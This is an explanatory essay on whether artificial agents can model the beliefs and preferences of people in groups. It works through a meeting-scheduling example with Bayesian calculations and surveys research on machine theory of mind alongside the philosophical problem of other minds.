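# Why theory of mind may fail for artificial agents in human groups

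## What it means for an agent to model the beliefs of a group

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, preferences and intentions to others and to use them to explain or predict what they do. People rely on it when they work together. For example, someone who guesses that a colleague has missed the new agenda will mention it. Many researchers hope that artificial agents, software that acts on people's behalf, can coordinate with people in the same way. Others doubt it, because an agent can observe only people's words and actions, not their beliefs or preferences.

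A team of six has a ten o'clock meeting in room B. At five to ten, Ana, a team member, walks into room A, where the coffee is. The team's scheduling agent detects where she is and can message her, move the meeting to room A, or do nothing. If Ana is mistaken about the room, a message would keep her from missing the start. But she may know where the meeting is and just want coffee, in which case the message would be a small nuisance. Moving the meeting would suit Ana either way, but the other five would have to change rooms.

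Agents with this sort of job are a standard example in the field. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) builds its discussion around a personal assistant that schedules meetings and negotiates with other people over them. Its list of what such an agent must do includes telling "mistakes from intentional deviations", which is the problem in Ana's case.

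### Beliefs, preferences and coordination

A belief is what an agent takes to be true. It need not be conscious; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) points out that an adult can have only a few of their beliefs in mind at any moment. Modellers often write a belief as a probability. For example, Ana might give a probability of 0.9 to the meeting being in room A. A preference is how an agent ranks outcomes, and modellers often write it as a number called a utility.

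Behaviour depends on both beliefs and preferences. Suppose that being at the meeting is worth 1 to Ana and a coffee, available only in room A, is worth 0.2. If she thinks the meeting is in room A with probability 0.9 and in room B with probability 0.1, she can expect 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 from going to A and only 0.1 from going to B, so she goes to A. If she is instead certain that the meeting is in B, she will go to A only if coffee is worth more than 1 to her. An agent that sees her walk to A cannot tell from the walk alone whether she expects the meeting to be there or values coffee more than the meeting.

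The phrase "theory of mind" goes back to Premack and Woodruff (1978), two psychologists who asked whether chimpanzees have one. They called it a theory because mental states are "not directly observable" and because a system of inferences about them yields predictions. Researchers still don't agree on what the phrase should mean for machines. In *ToM4AI 2026*, the proceedings of a workshop on the subject, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) describe a "ravine" between how scientists and engineers understand it. It is useful to have a looser term as well, "partner model", for whatever an agent uses to predict another member of the group, whether or not it represents beliefs. For example, a record that Ana goes to room A most mornings is a partner model, even though it contains nothing about her mind.

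Attributions can nest, and the depth of nesting is the order of theory of mind. "Ana believes the meeting is in room A" is first order. "Ana believes that Ben believes the meeting is in room A" is second order. *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) numbers from zero, so its depth zero is first order here. Premack and Woodruff thought that about four steps of nesting make humans uncomfortable.

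The meeting is also a coordination problem, a situation in which each member's best action depends on what the others do and more than one combination of actions would work. It would be fine for all six to go to room A or all six to room B, but not for three to go to each. The philosopher David Lewis opened *Convention* (1969) with almost the same case, in which two people want to meet and care little where. He went on to drivers choosing a side of the road and campers who must search for firewood in different directions. In each case, some combinations are equilibria, meaning that no one could have done better by acting differently alone. There are usually several equilibria, so each person needs some expectation about what the others will do.

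### The false-belief test

The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised the classic test of theory of mind in 1983, for use with children. In the version that the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes, Jill puts a toy in a drawer and leaves, and the toy is moved to a cupboard while she is away. The child is then asked where Jill will look when she comes back. A child who considers only where the toy is now will pick the cupboard. To pick the drawer, the child has to understand that Jill will act on her belief even though it is now false. Children all over the world go from consistently wrong to consistently right, typically in the preschool years. Researchers still dispute whether infants or apes understand false beliefs.

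To pass the false-belief task, a child needs more than an understanding that beliefs can be false. Bloom and German (2000) note that the child must also follow two characters through a story, realise that one of them could not have seen the object being moved, and remember both its old place and its new one. A child who fails may have had trouble with any of these.

Computer scientists adopted the test. *Machine Theory of Mind*, a 2018 paper, examined whether a neural network trained to predict other agents would learn that those agents can act on false beliefs. Large language models later began to pass written versions of the test, and *Mind or Message?* (2026) describes the continuing debate among researchers over whether the models represent other minds at all. Mirsky and colleagues accept that models have passed these tests, but say that performance still depends on how the task is worded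 and that a good score does not establish sound social reasoning over a long interaction.

A more basic reason the scheduling agent could pass this test and still mishandle Ana is that the test supplies the kind of information that the agent lacks about Ana. The child is told where the toy really is and that Jill was away, and can assume that Jill wants the toy. The child only has to work out Jill's belief, and the question makes it obvious that her belief is what matters. The scheduling agent isn't told whether Ana opened the invitation or whether she wants to be at the meeting. Unless it knows that she wants to be there, her walk is poor evidence about her belief.

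Wagner and colleagues make a related criticism that the language model tests derived from this one are static, because the model watches and answers but never takes part. The tests also don't measure whether the model can decide, before it infers anything, if a situation calls for thinking about someone's mind and how deeply. An agent that reasons about people's beliefs every time they go to get coffee will bother them.

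The agent's own actions also change what people believe. A message to Ana may correct her belief, while moving the meeting would make five true beliefs false until the notices arrive. Researchers therefore distinguish literal theory of mind, which is correctly answering questions about another's beliefs or behaviour, from functional theory of mind, which is acting well with a partner by adapting to what that partner knows, wants and does.

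### Four things "impenetrable" can mean

Sceptics tend to call other minds impenetrable or opaque. Either word can stand for four different claims, some much stronger than others.

The mildest is that beliefs are hidden, so everyone must infer them because no one can observe them directly. Premack and Woodruff built this into their definition, and hardly anyone denies it. It raises the old philosophical problem of how anyone knows what another person thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* lists the usual replies, which appeal to analogy with one's own case, to the best explanation of behaviour, or to testimony. But a hidden belief can still be easy to infer. If Ana writes "getting coffee, start without me", the agent can't observe her belief but has excellent grounds for inferring it.

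A belief is underdetermined when the available evidence fits several attributions equally well. Ana's walk is an example, since either a mistake about the room or a strong taste for coffee could produce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief notes that someone who expects rain will take an umbrella only if they also think it will keep the water off and do not want to get wet. The belief alone therefore implies no particular behaviour.

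Premack and Woodruff met this difficulty in their first experiment. They showed a chimpanzee called Sarah videotapes of a person struggling with a problem, such as bananas out of reach, and then offered her photographs, one of which showed the solution. She chose correctly 21 times out of 24. They took this as a sign that Sarah attributed a purpose and some knowledge to the person. But they conceded that she might just have been completing a familiar sequence, or choosing what she would have done herself, and that they could not tell from this experiment which explanation was right. They then proposed other experiments that might settle it, which is the normal response to underdetermination and sometimes works.

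It would not work if the belief were indeterminate, meaning that no fact makes one of the fitting attributions the right one. Whether beliefs can be indeterminate depends on what beliefs are. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that to have a belief is to behave in a pattern that an observer can capture by attributing beliefs and desires and then expecting rational action. On this view, a woman who boards up her windows and stocks up on food believes that a hurricane may be coming, because attributing that belief to her makes sense of what she does. Donald Davidson held a similar view, based on how one would interpret a speaker of an unknown language. Both accepted the consequence that two incompatible interpretations may sometimes do equally well, and that there may then be no fact about which is correct. But if beliefs are representations stored in the head, a view whose core most contemporary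 philosophers of mind accept, Ana's head may well hold an answer that her behaviour does not reveal.

According to the last claim, an agent can know other people's minds and still not know what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives an example in which two people want to have dinner together, at Luigi's or at Fabio's. Each gets 1 if they end up in the same place and 0 if they do not, and neither cares which place it is. Suppose each knows all of this about the other, but neither has any expectation about where the other will go. Then neither has a reason to pick one restaurant over the other, even though there is nothing more to learn about either mind. In a variant, one diner prefers Luigi's and the other prefers Fabio's, with payoffs of 2 and 1 at Luigi's and 1 and 2 at Fabio's. Full knowledge of these preferences shows what the conflict is but does not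 resolve it.

These claims are easy to confuse, but an argument for one does not establish the others. Beliefs can be hidden without being underdetermined, as Ana's note about the coffee shows. Her walk underdetermines her belief, but she may still have a definite belief that one walk is too little evidence to reveal. Even real indeterminacy might not harm an agent. If two interpretations fit everything Ana does and would do, they predict the same response to a message, so the agent can use either. The restaurant problem would remain even if agents could read minds perfectly, so it is not evidence that minds are hard to read.

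### What a group adds

"The beliefs of a group" here means the beliefs of its members, including what they believe about one another, rather than an opinion the group holds as a single body. *GroupToM-Bench* (2026), a test for AI models, makes a similar distinction, with three levels for the belief, desire and intention of individuals and four more for the dynamics that appear once people interact.

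Members of a group know different things. A task in *EnactToM* (2026), another set of tests, requires three agents to put a picture frame in the right cabinet. One agent knows which cabinet is right but may not enter the kitchen, where the cabinet is. Another knows where the frame is but may not enter that room. The third has no private knowledge of either location. Each agent may send only one message, so to use it well, an agent needs some idea of what each of the others doesn't know.

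Members' beliefs also go out of date at different times. *SpatialToM* (2026) sensibly instructs its models to update the record of a person's belief only on evidence that the person perceived or learned of a change, and otherwise to keep the old belief. Suppose the scheduling agent moves the meeting to room A and four of the six members open the notice. The record should then show that four people believe the meeting is in room A and two still believe it is in room B, whatever the calendar now shows. More generally, Mirsky and colleagues argue that a useful model of people in a group must keep track of whose belief it represents, what supports the inference, and whether it is still current.

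The number of expectations to keep track of grows quickly. By Lewis's count, a member of a group of m people can have as many as (m − 1)ⁿ nth-order expectations about one thing. Each member of Ana's team of six can therefore have up to 5 first-order expectations, 25 second-order and 125 third-order. No one needs them all, and Lewis did not suppose that people work through them, but some of the nested ones matter in groups. For example, Ben may go to room A only because he thinks Ana thinks the meeting has moved.

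Small doubts about individuals also add up. If the agent gives each of the six a 90 per cent chance of having seen a notice, independently of the others, the chance that all six have seen it is only about 53 per cent. In an extreme case, Lewis would not send ten dollars to a millionaire who will share his fortune among a thousand men if every one of them sends him that amount, but who will keep whatever arrives if even one does not.

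Finally, one action has to suit several people. The agent can word a message for Ana alone, but it cannot put the same meeting in room A for her and in room B for Ben. If Ana wants the coffee and Ben wants the quiet, even an accurate model of both doesn't determine whose wish should prevail. Mirsky and colleagues warn that combining several people's positions into a single recommendation can hide whose priorities won.

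### Three positions

One position is that the scheduling agent should estimate what Ana and the others believe and want, and act on that estimate. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that this ability plays a crucial role when human groups collaborate successfully. The opposing position is that the agent has no access to other minds of the kind this requires, so its picture of Ana will be a guess, however confident it looks. A third position is that groups coordinate through norms, roles and public commitments, and that the agent would do better to rely on those than on a model of Ana's mind. Wagner and colleagues give this third position some support, although they want better theory of mind in machines. They report that in cooperative tasks, humans and other animals can get by with very shallow models of one another and rely on shared norms instead.

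## The case for coordinating by modelling minds

The case for having the scheduling agent model Ana's mind requires only that attributing beliefs and preferences to her helps the agent predict what she will do, and that its mistakes are tolerable. The agent doesn't need direct access to her thoughts. People also routinely coordinate using guesses about one another that they never check.

### Prediction without access

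In his 1981 essay *True Believers*, Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, one uses its material make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as designed, as people do when they trust an alarm clock without knowing what is inside. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expects it to act accordingly. A colleague who takes the intentional stance towards Ana could reason, without knowing anything about her brain, that she got the invitation, wants to hear about the budget, and will therefore be in room B at ten.

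Dennett responded to an objection from another philosopher, Robert Nozick, who imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict everything people do from the movements of particles, including a day's trading on Wall Street. These Martians would not need to attribute beliefs to people. Dennett answered that they would be missing something real. A human can predict that a driver who stops at a shop for a bottle will get back into the car, but a Martian who had traced every turn of the route would have no idea how the human knew. The human has noticed a pattern that holds despite many differences in physical detail, and Dennett thought that talk of beliefs and desires describes such patterns.

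The rival view is that beliefs are states inside the head, so asking whether someone has a belief is like asking whether they have a virus. Dennett held instead that beliefs are objective but that only someone using the intentional stance can discern them. If Dennett is right, an agent that could predict everything Ana does could be wrong about very little of what she believes.

*Machine Theory of Mind*, a paper from DeepMind, adopts a similar standard. It points out that people interact without estimating one another's neural activity, and it judges a model of another agent by how much that model helps with prediction and planning.

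A common objection to Dennett is that if the intentional stance does not describe real inner states, its success is a mystery. Michael's *The intentional stance and cultural learning* offers a partial explanation. Young children take the stance towards adults, which helps them learn from those adults and become more like them. This makes the children easier for others to predict using the stance. If this is right, the stance should work less well on people whose upbringing was very different from the observer's, and a designer would want to know whose behaviour an agent's assumptions are based on.

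### Why not just learn people's habits?

Dennett's argument justifies any attribution that predicts well, but a partner model that only records habits, such as Ana's mornings in room A, might also predict well. The case for modelling minds therefore needs a reason to think that beliefs and preferences add something to a record of habits.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) lists understanding as one of four capabilities that cooperation needs, along with communication, commitment and institutions. It defines understanding broadly, as adequately taking into account the consequences of one's actions, the behaviour of others, or the causes of that behaviour, such as beliefs and preferences. An agent's predictions can be implicit, as when evolution has shaped an animal to respond well to its neighbours.

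Dafoe and colleagues base their case for modelling minds on strategy, meaning how someone would act in response to each thing that others might do. To keep an arrangement going, each party needs to know enough about the other's strategy to tell whether cooperating is worthwhile. Knowing the strategies would be enough, without knowing anyone's beliefs. But nobody can observe a strategy, only the moves it has produced so far. Most games have far too many possible strategies to work through, and people sometimes have reasons to misrepresent theirs. Dafoe and colleagues therefore conclude that agents often do well to understand the causes of behaviour instead.

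This seems right to the extent that a few beliefs and preferences imply what someone would do in many situations, including new ones. Suppose the office manager moves the coffee machine from room A to room B. Ana's past mornings still suggest she will go to room A, but an agent that has worked out that she goes there for the coffee will expect her in room B, as long as she has heard about the move.

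The advantage is greatest when a group has to change what it does. Dafoe and colleagues note that experience can sustain an existing arrangement or even produce one, as when a sports team trains until its members move together without thinking. But people can't learn from experience whether an untried arrangement would be better or would last. If the scheduling agent is to propose moving the weekly meeting to the afternoon, it has no record of afternoon meetings, so it needs some idea of what each member wants and what each expects the others to accept.

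In their driving examples, a self-driving car benefits from knowing whether a pedestrian walking fast while looking at a phone has noticed the car, and whether another driver is trying to cut across several lanes. In each case, the person's movement so far could lead to more than one next move.

Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that more insight does not always help. In their example, two players can each gain by cheating the other and know exactly how many rounds they will play. Players who can reason far enough will see that cheating pays in the last round, therefore also in the round before, and so on back to the start, so they never cooperate. Players who reason less deeply can keep cooperating for a while.

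### From better members to better groups

Harré, Drysdale and Ruiz-Serra (2025), in *An AI Theory of Mind Can Enhance Our Collective Intelligence*, argue that theory of mind improves what a group can do, and they expect artificial agents that have it to contribute as people do. Their main evidence from human groups is a study by the psychologist Anita Woolley and her colleagues, who found that some groups do better than others across many kinds of task, much as some individuals do. Groups scored higher when their members shared the talking more evenly and did better on Reading the Mind in the Eyes, a test of judging what people in photographs are thinking or feeling from their eyes alone. Scores did not depend strongly on the members' average or highest intelligence.

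That is decent evidence that socially perceptive people make groups better. But it is a correlation, and reading an expression is a different skill from tracking who has seen which notice. The evidence also comes from people, who bring much more to a group than what the test measures.

Harré and colleagues also built a small mathematical model in which two agents face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.25 and the other loses 0.25. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and produce nothing, although both would be better off cooperating. Half the time, a third agent receives a signal that cooperation between the other two would now be valuable, but at first it can do nothing with this information.

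In the second version of the model, the third agent knows what motivates the other two and can influence their preferences, for example by talking to them. When the signal comes, the third agent changes the payoffs so that a lone defector gets only 0.75 and a lone cooperator gains 0.25. Each of the two then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does, and the third agent takes a tenth of what they earn. Harré and colleagues measure collective intelligence as the information the group's past state gives about its present state, minus the information each member's past gives about that member's own present. By this measure, collective intelligence rises from 0 bits to 1 bit.

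The model shows clearly how one perceptive member could be enough, since the other two never think about anyone's mind. But the third agent starts out with correct knowledge of their preferences and the power to change them. The model therefore does not show whether it could have learned those preferences. The measure also does not track success. Harré and colleagues applied it to an old experiment in which a monkey played a guessing game against a computer. As the computer got better at exploiting patterns in the monkey's choices, the measure fell from about 0.1 bits to less than 0.01, because the monkey learned to play less predictably. The players were opponents, so this does not contradict the argument about cooperation, but it means that modelling a partner need not raise the measure.

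### Working back from an action to a belief

An agent that is going to attribute beliefs needs a procedure for doing so. The usual one is Bayesian theory of mind, which Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, calls the mainstream approach to uncertainty in the field. It has two parts. A planning model gives the probability of each action for someone with a given belief and preference. Bayes' rule then runs the model backwards, from the action to the belief and preference:

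P(belief, preference | action) ∝ P(action | belief, preference) × P(belief, preference)

The last term is the prior, the probability the agent gave that combination before it saw the action. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the agent calculates the right-hand side for every combination and then scales the results to add up to 1.

Planning models usually assume that people tend to choose the best option but sometimes don't. In a standard version, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β controls how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and when β is large the person almost always picks the best option.

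Ana's walk to room A has two possible explanations. She may mistakenly think that the meeting is there, with coffee worth only 0.2 to her and being at the meeting worth 1. Or she may know that the meeting is in room B, but value coffee at 1.8 this morning. If she is mistaken and certain of her belief, her expected utility is 1.2 for room A and 0 for room B, so with β = 2.75 she walks to A with a probability of about 0.96. If she wants coffee, the utilities are 1.8 and 1, and the probability is 0.90. These probabilities are so close that the agent can infer almost nothing from the walk about which explanation is correct.

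Suppose that Ana opens her calendar, which shows room B, and still walks to room A. If she had been mistaken, the calendar should have corrected her. Room A would then be worth only 0.2 to her, for the coffee, against 1 for room B, and by the same formula, the chance that she walks to A anyway is 0.1. If she wants coffee, she learns nothing new from the calendar and the probability stays at 0.9.

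Say that the agent began with a probability of 0.7 that she was mistaken and 0.3 that she wanted coffee, perhaps because people on this team often go to the wrong room. Assume also that she was equally likely to open the calendar either way. Then the update is:

- Mistaken: 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07
- Coffee: 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27

Dividing each by their sum, 0.34, gives about 0.21 for a mistake and 0.79 for coffee. The agent has switched to coffee as the more likely explanation, using only what Ana did and what was on her screen.

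The agent still has to decide what to do. Suppose that a message gains 1 if Ana is mistaken, because she gets to the meeting, and loses 0.1 if she isn't, because it annoys her. Before she opened the calendar, the expected value of a message was 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.67. Afterwards it is 0.21 × 1 − 0.79 × 0.1, or about 0.13. Doing nothing has a value of 0, so the agent should still send the message, even though it now thinks she probably just wants coffee. If Ana were on the phone to a client, so that an unnecessary message would lose 0.4, the expected value would be about −0.11 and the agent should not send one.

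Moving the meeting to room A would benefit Ana by 1 under either explanation. If the move leaves each of the other five worse off by 0.3, the total change is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The agent can therefore reject this option without knowing what Ana believes.

### How well this matches human judgement

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people reason in roughly this way. Its 16 participants watched animations of a hungry student looking for lunch on a campus with three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) but only two parking spots. In one animation, the student can see the Korean truck from the start. He walks past it and around a building, finds the Lebanese truck on the other side, and goes back to the Korean one. Participants judged that he most wanted Mexican food and had expected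 to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although that truck never appears.

The Bayesian model makes the same inference. It extends the calculation about Ana with a term for what the student could see from each position and another for how seeing it would change his beliefs. Across 73 scenarios, its estimates correlated with participants' average judgements at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs, where 1 is a perfect match.

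The researchers also tried simpler models. One assumed that the student always knew where the trucks were, and it did moderately well on desires, at 0.72, but had no success on beliefs. Another used only cues from the student's movement, such as whether he was heading towards a truck. It matched the full model on beliefs, at 0.77, but scored only 0.62 on desires.

In a second experiment, participants could not see where three food carts were and had to infer their locations from the path of someone who could. The full model correlated with their judgements at 0.91, compared with 0.61 for the movement cues. This ability is useful in a group. If Ben walks up to room B, looks through the glass and turns back, the agent can infer that another team is probably in there.

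One model with few adjustable parts comes impressively close to human intuition, which supports the claim that people attribute beliefs in a roughly Bayesian way. But the scheduling agent needs information about how often such attributions are correct. The experiments cannot show this, because they measured agreement with people's judgements about an animated student who had no beliefs.

### Planning over what partners believe

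A message to Ana helps only if it changes her belief and the new belief changes what she does. To plan properly, the agent has to predict both changes. In the earlier calculation, the benefit of a message was a fixed number.

The student in the food-truck model plans with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which models someone who cannot see the whole situation. The student assigns a probability to each possible state of the world, updates those probabilities after new observations, and chooses actions based on their expected long-run reward. An interactive POMDP extends this to several agents that model one another. For the scheduling agent, the uncertain state would then include what Ana and the others believe and want, as well as which rooms are free.

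Suppose Ana is mistaken, has not opened her calendar, and reads messages promptly 80 per cent of the time. If she reads this one, she will believe the meeting is in room B, and under the planning model above there is a 90 per cent chance that she will go there. The message therefore has a 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent chance of getting her to the meeting. The agent could compare this with phoning her, which she would be more likely to notice but would find more annoying.

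Interactive POMDPs arrange these models in levels. An agent at level 0 does not model anyone else's reasoning, and an agent at any higher level models the others as one level below itself. Baker and colleagues note that their set-up is a simple case, in which a level-1 observer watches a level-0 student. The scheduling agent would need a further level if Ben's choice of room depended on what he thought Ana had read. The computation required increases steeply with each extra level and each extra person.

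### Learning the model instead of building it

Someone has to write the planning model. This is manageable for food trucks, but nobody knows how to write down everything that affects where an office worker goes at 9:55. In 2018, *Machine Theory of Mind* instead used a neural network called ToMnet, which learned to predict agents by watching many of them.

ToMnet has three parts. The first summarises how an agent behaved in past episodes, the second summarises what it has done so far in the current episode, and the third uses both summaries to predict what it will do next. The network has no built-in assumption that agents have goals or plan. The agents it observed were programs that moved around small grids to collect coloured objects.

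To test for false beliefs, the researchers used agents that could see only the squares near them. An agent would see the object it preferred, then have to go somewhere else before coming back for it. While it was away, the objects sometimes swapped places. ToMnet observed the whole grid, including any swap. When the swap happened out of the agent's sight, ToMnet correctly predicted that the agent would head back to the old location. It learned to do so even when its training contained no swaps. However, its predictions were slightly imprecise about what agents could see, and it overestimated how much distant changes would affect them.

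A learned model still has a prior, which comes from the agents it was trained on. ToMnet predicted new agents better when it had trained on agents of the same kind. It learned from behaviour alone that agents can act on false beliefs, but it could not output what those beliefs were. To add this ability, the researchers had the observed agents report their own beliefs and trained ToMnet on the reports. They acknowledged that this depends on access to other agents' beliefs, which is not available in the same way for people.

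### Agents that use a model of their partner

ToMnet only observed other agents, but Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, built agents that act on their models of a partner. In active inference, an agent scores each possible plan by how well the expected results match its preferences and how much it expects to learn. Each agent keeps two sets of beliefs, its own and those it attributes to its partner. It first predicts what the partner would do given the partner's beliefs and goals, then works out its own best response to each likely move. It repeats this for up to three steps ahead.

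Two tasks on a three-by-three grid tested whether theory of mind helps agents coordinate. In one, two agents start in opposite corners and have to swap places. The shortest route for both goes through the centre, but if they enter the same square, they get stuck there permanently. Two agents without theory of mind both went for the centre and got stuck. When one of them had theory of mind, it predicted that the other would go through the centre, so it went around.

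In the other task, both agents knew of an apple in one corner, and other apples could appear elsewhere. Without theory of mind, both went to the known apple and only one ate. With theory of mind, one agent left that apple to its partner and found another, so both ate. The agents did not communicate in either task, and neither had a built-in preference for cooperating.

Pitliya and colleagues describe this as inferring others' beliefs solely from observable behaviour. But the agent with theory of mind already knew its partner's goals. In Ana's case, that would be like telling the scheduling agent that she wants to attend the meeting, which is half of what it has to find out. The partner also had no false beliefs for the agent to detect. In the swapping task, both agents could see where everyone was, and in the apple task they started with the same information.

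The study also compared theory of mind with a weak alternative. In the swapping task, the agents without theory of mind expected their partner to move at random. They would also have avoided the collision if they had simply assumed that their partner would take the shortest path to its corner. So the study shows that predicting a partner helps, but not that the prediction has to involve beliefs. Pitliya and colleagues present it as a proof of concept, and say that future work should include statistical comparisons over many runs, as well as tests in which several agents have theory of mind. Those tests could easily give a different result, since two agents that each expect the other to take the centre might both go around it, or both leave the apple.

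### What the position concedes

Behaviour alone does not reveal beliefs, and the researchers who developed Bayesian theory of mind recognised this. In *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011) call the inference "fundamentally ill-posed", for the reason Ana's walk illustrates. They also found that beliefs are harder to infer than desires. For example, reaching for a glass shows what someone wants, but no movement shows as directly what they think is in it.

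The agent's choice between such explanations depends heavily on its priors. If the scheduling agent had begun with a probability of 0.95 that Ana was mistaken, the same calendar and the same walk would have lowered it only to about 0.68, and the agent would still have favoured that explanation. Supporters can reply that people rely on priors too, and that a team's history is a reasonable source for them. For a new colleague, who has no history with the team, Cuzzolin proposes that a machine should start by simulating others with its own thinking process, as children seem to do. This works for children because the people around them think in much the same way they do, but a scheduling agent has less reason to assume that its colleagues think like it.

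The agent can also consider only the explanations that a person or its training has given it. If Ana is going to room A to fetch a colleague, the calculation above will divide the probability between two wrong explanations, a mistake and coffee. People who plan badly cause a similar problem. In the 2011 experiment, a few animations showed the student taking a detour that no combination of beliefs and desires in the model could explain, and these produced most of the largest disagreements between the model and the participants.

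These problems are not fatal if the agent's predictions are useful often enough, which only trials with real partners can establish. How often is enough depends on how much harm a mistake does. If the agent leaves Ana alone whenever it estimates a 0.21 chance that she will go to the wrong room, and its probabilities are accurate, she will do so on about one such morning in five. Many teams could accept that, but a self-driving car would have to brake if it estimated the same chance that a pedestrian had not seen it.

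## The case that other minds cannot be reached

Supporters of mind modelling regard the scheduling agent's mistakes about Ana as ordinary error, which a better prior or more evidence would reduce. But some philosophers argue that nobody can infer a mind from behaviour without an assumption they cannot check, or that behaviour may leave open what someone believes, even in principle. Research on how people understand one another also raises doubt about whether they succeed by getting the facts about other minds right.

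### Generalising from one's own case

Ben usually knows what he himself is thinking without looking for evidence. He can learn what Ana is thinking only from what she says and does. A sceptic can turn this difference into an argument:

1. Ben observes Ana's behaviour but never her thoughts or feelings.
2. To infer her thoughts from her behaviour, he needs to know which thoughts go with which behaviour.
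3. He has only ever observed the two together in himself.
4. One case is too little evidence for a conclusion about everyone else.
5. So Ben does not know what Ana is thinking, or even that she thinks at all.

In 1865 the philosopher John Stuart Mill used what is now called the argument from analogy to defend the belief that other people have minds. Other people have bodies like his, he wrote, and show the outward signs that feelings cause in him, so he took them to have feelings too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records three objections. The first is that nobody can check the conclusion, and the second is that the argument generalises from a single case. The third comes from Norman Malcolm, who followed Wittgenstein in denying that anyone learns what pain is by looking inward. If the word "pain" stood for something that only the speaker could inspect, there would be no difference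 between the speaker using it correctly and merely believing so.

Directly checking what another mind experiences is logically impossible, so better equipment would not help. A. J. Ayer concluded that even telepathy is "no better than the telephone". If Ben had Ana's experience, it would be his, not hers. People therefore lack direct access to other minds, just as machines do.

The single-case objection has better answers. Ayer pointed out that a person observes their own thoughts and behaviour together many times, in many situations. Alec Hyslop thought it was a mistake to infer similar causes from similar behaviour, since Ana's behaviour might have some other cause. He instead inferred similar effects from similar causes: Ben's physical states cause his thoughts, and Ana is in physical states much like his, so she has thoughts much like his. Benham, in *Analogies and Other Minds*, argues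 that analogies can be uniquely suited to drawing conclusions from single instances, but concedes that this does not remove every difficulty.

Many philosophers no longer rely on the analogy. They argue that Ben should believe Ana has a mind because that explains what he observes better than the alternatives do, which is also why physicists believe in electrons. One alternative Robert Pargetter lists is that God works other people like puppets. The argument from explanation seems to be the best reply to the sceptic, because it doesn't require Ana to resemble Ben and so also covers animals very unlike him. Andrew Melnyk objected that outward behaviour is not enough evidence for a mind unless one also draws on one's own case. If he is right, the best reply combines this argument with the analogy.

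However, none of this is much use to the scheduling agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia separates a "thick" doubt, whether other people have minds at all, from a "thin" one, whether someone is wrong about what another person is thinking or feeling. The agent's designers can assume that Ana has a mind, but the agent still has to work out, case by case, thin questions such as whether she went to room A for the meeting or the coffee.

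### An observer with no case of its own

Mill's argument is much weaker for a machine. The scheduling agent has no body like Ana's, and nobody has established that it has feelings whose outward signs it could learn. Hyslop's version fails too, because a computer chip and a brain are not similar causes.

This is a practical problem for Cuzzolin's proposal that a machine should start by simulating others with its own thinking. Psychologists call the view that people understand one another this way simulation theory. In *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI*, van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2025) note that theory of mind already varies among humans for neurological and cultural reasons. They expect larger differences with an entity that neither perceives nor processes the world as humans do. An agent that has never been tired at five to ten or wanted a coffee may predict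 Ana's behaviour poorly if it works out what it would do in her position.

A machine may have one advantage over Ben, though. He starts from one mind, whereas a language model learns from text in which many people describe what they thought, wanted and did next. Some philosophers hold that testimony is a basic source of knowledge about other minds, and the model has plenty of testimony. But it has no experience of its own to compare the descriptions with. That probably matters little for predicting where someone who writes "desperate for coffee" will go. It could matter more for things that people rarely write down because everyone with a body knows them.

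A machine can still use the argument from best explanation, because that argument does not depend on the machine resembling the person whose mind it infers. The Bayesian calculation about Ana was roughly an argument of this kind, and it did not require the agent to be like her.

### Belief and meaning have to be worked out together

If Ana tells the agent what she thinks, the agent still has to know what her words mean. The American philosophers W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson argued that this is harder than it looks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* sets out both arguments.

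Quine imagined a translator among speakers of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The translator guesses that this means "rabbit" and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" when other rabbits appear, and when an owl does. The speaker agrees about the rabbits and disagrees about the owl. But these answers fit "undetached part of a rabbit" just as well, because wherever there is a rabbit there are parts of one.

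The translator could point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask if this gavagai is the same as that one. If the speaker says yes, "gavagai" seems not to mean "rabbit part", since an ear is not a foot. But the translator also had to translate the phrase for "is the same as". If that phrase means "is part of the same rabbit as", "gavagai" could still mean "rabbit part".

Quine's conclusion was that meaning is indeterminate. A simple version of the argument goes:

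1. Only facts about behaviour, such as which sentences a speaker accepts and when, could make one translation correct.
2. Incompatible translations fit all of these facts.
3. So there is no fact about which translation is correct.

The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that every scientific theory goes beyond its evidence, yet nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine replied that translation has a further problem, because even someone who had settled on a complete theory of nature would still have a free choice between translations.

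That reply depends on the first premise. If what a speaker means also depends on how her brain represents rabbits, a complete theory of nature might well settle the matter. Anyone who thinks beliefs are representations in the head has reason to reject the premise. Other critics point out that the conclusion would also apply to a speaker's own language, so Ana would not know what she meant by her own words. Nick Bostrom, in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, accepts some indeterminacy but argues that it comes in degrees and is probably not very high. Quine himself never thought translation was impossible in practice. A translator chooses "rabbit" because it makes conversation go more smoothly.

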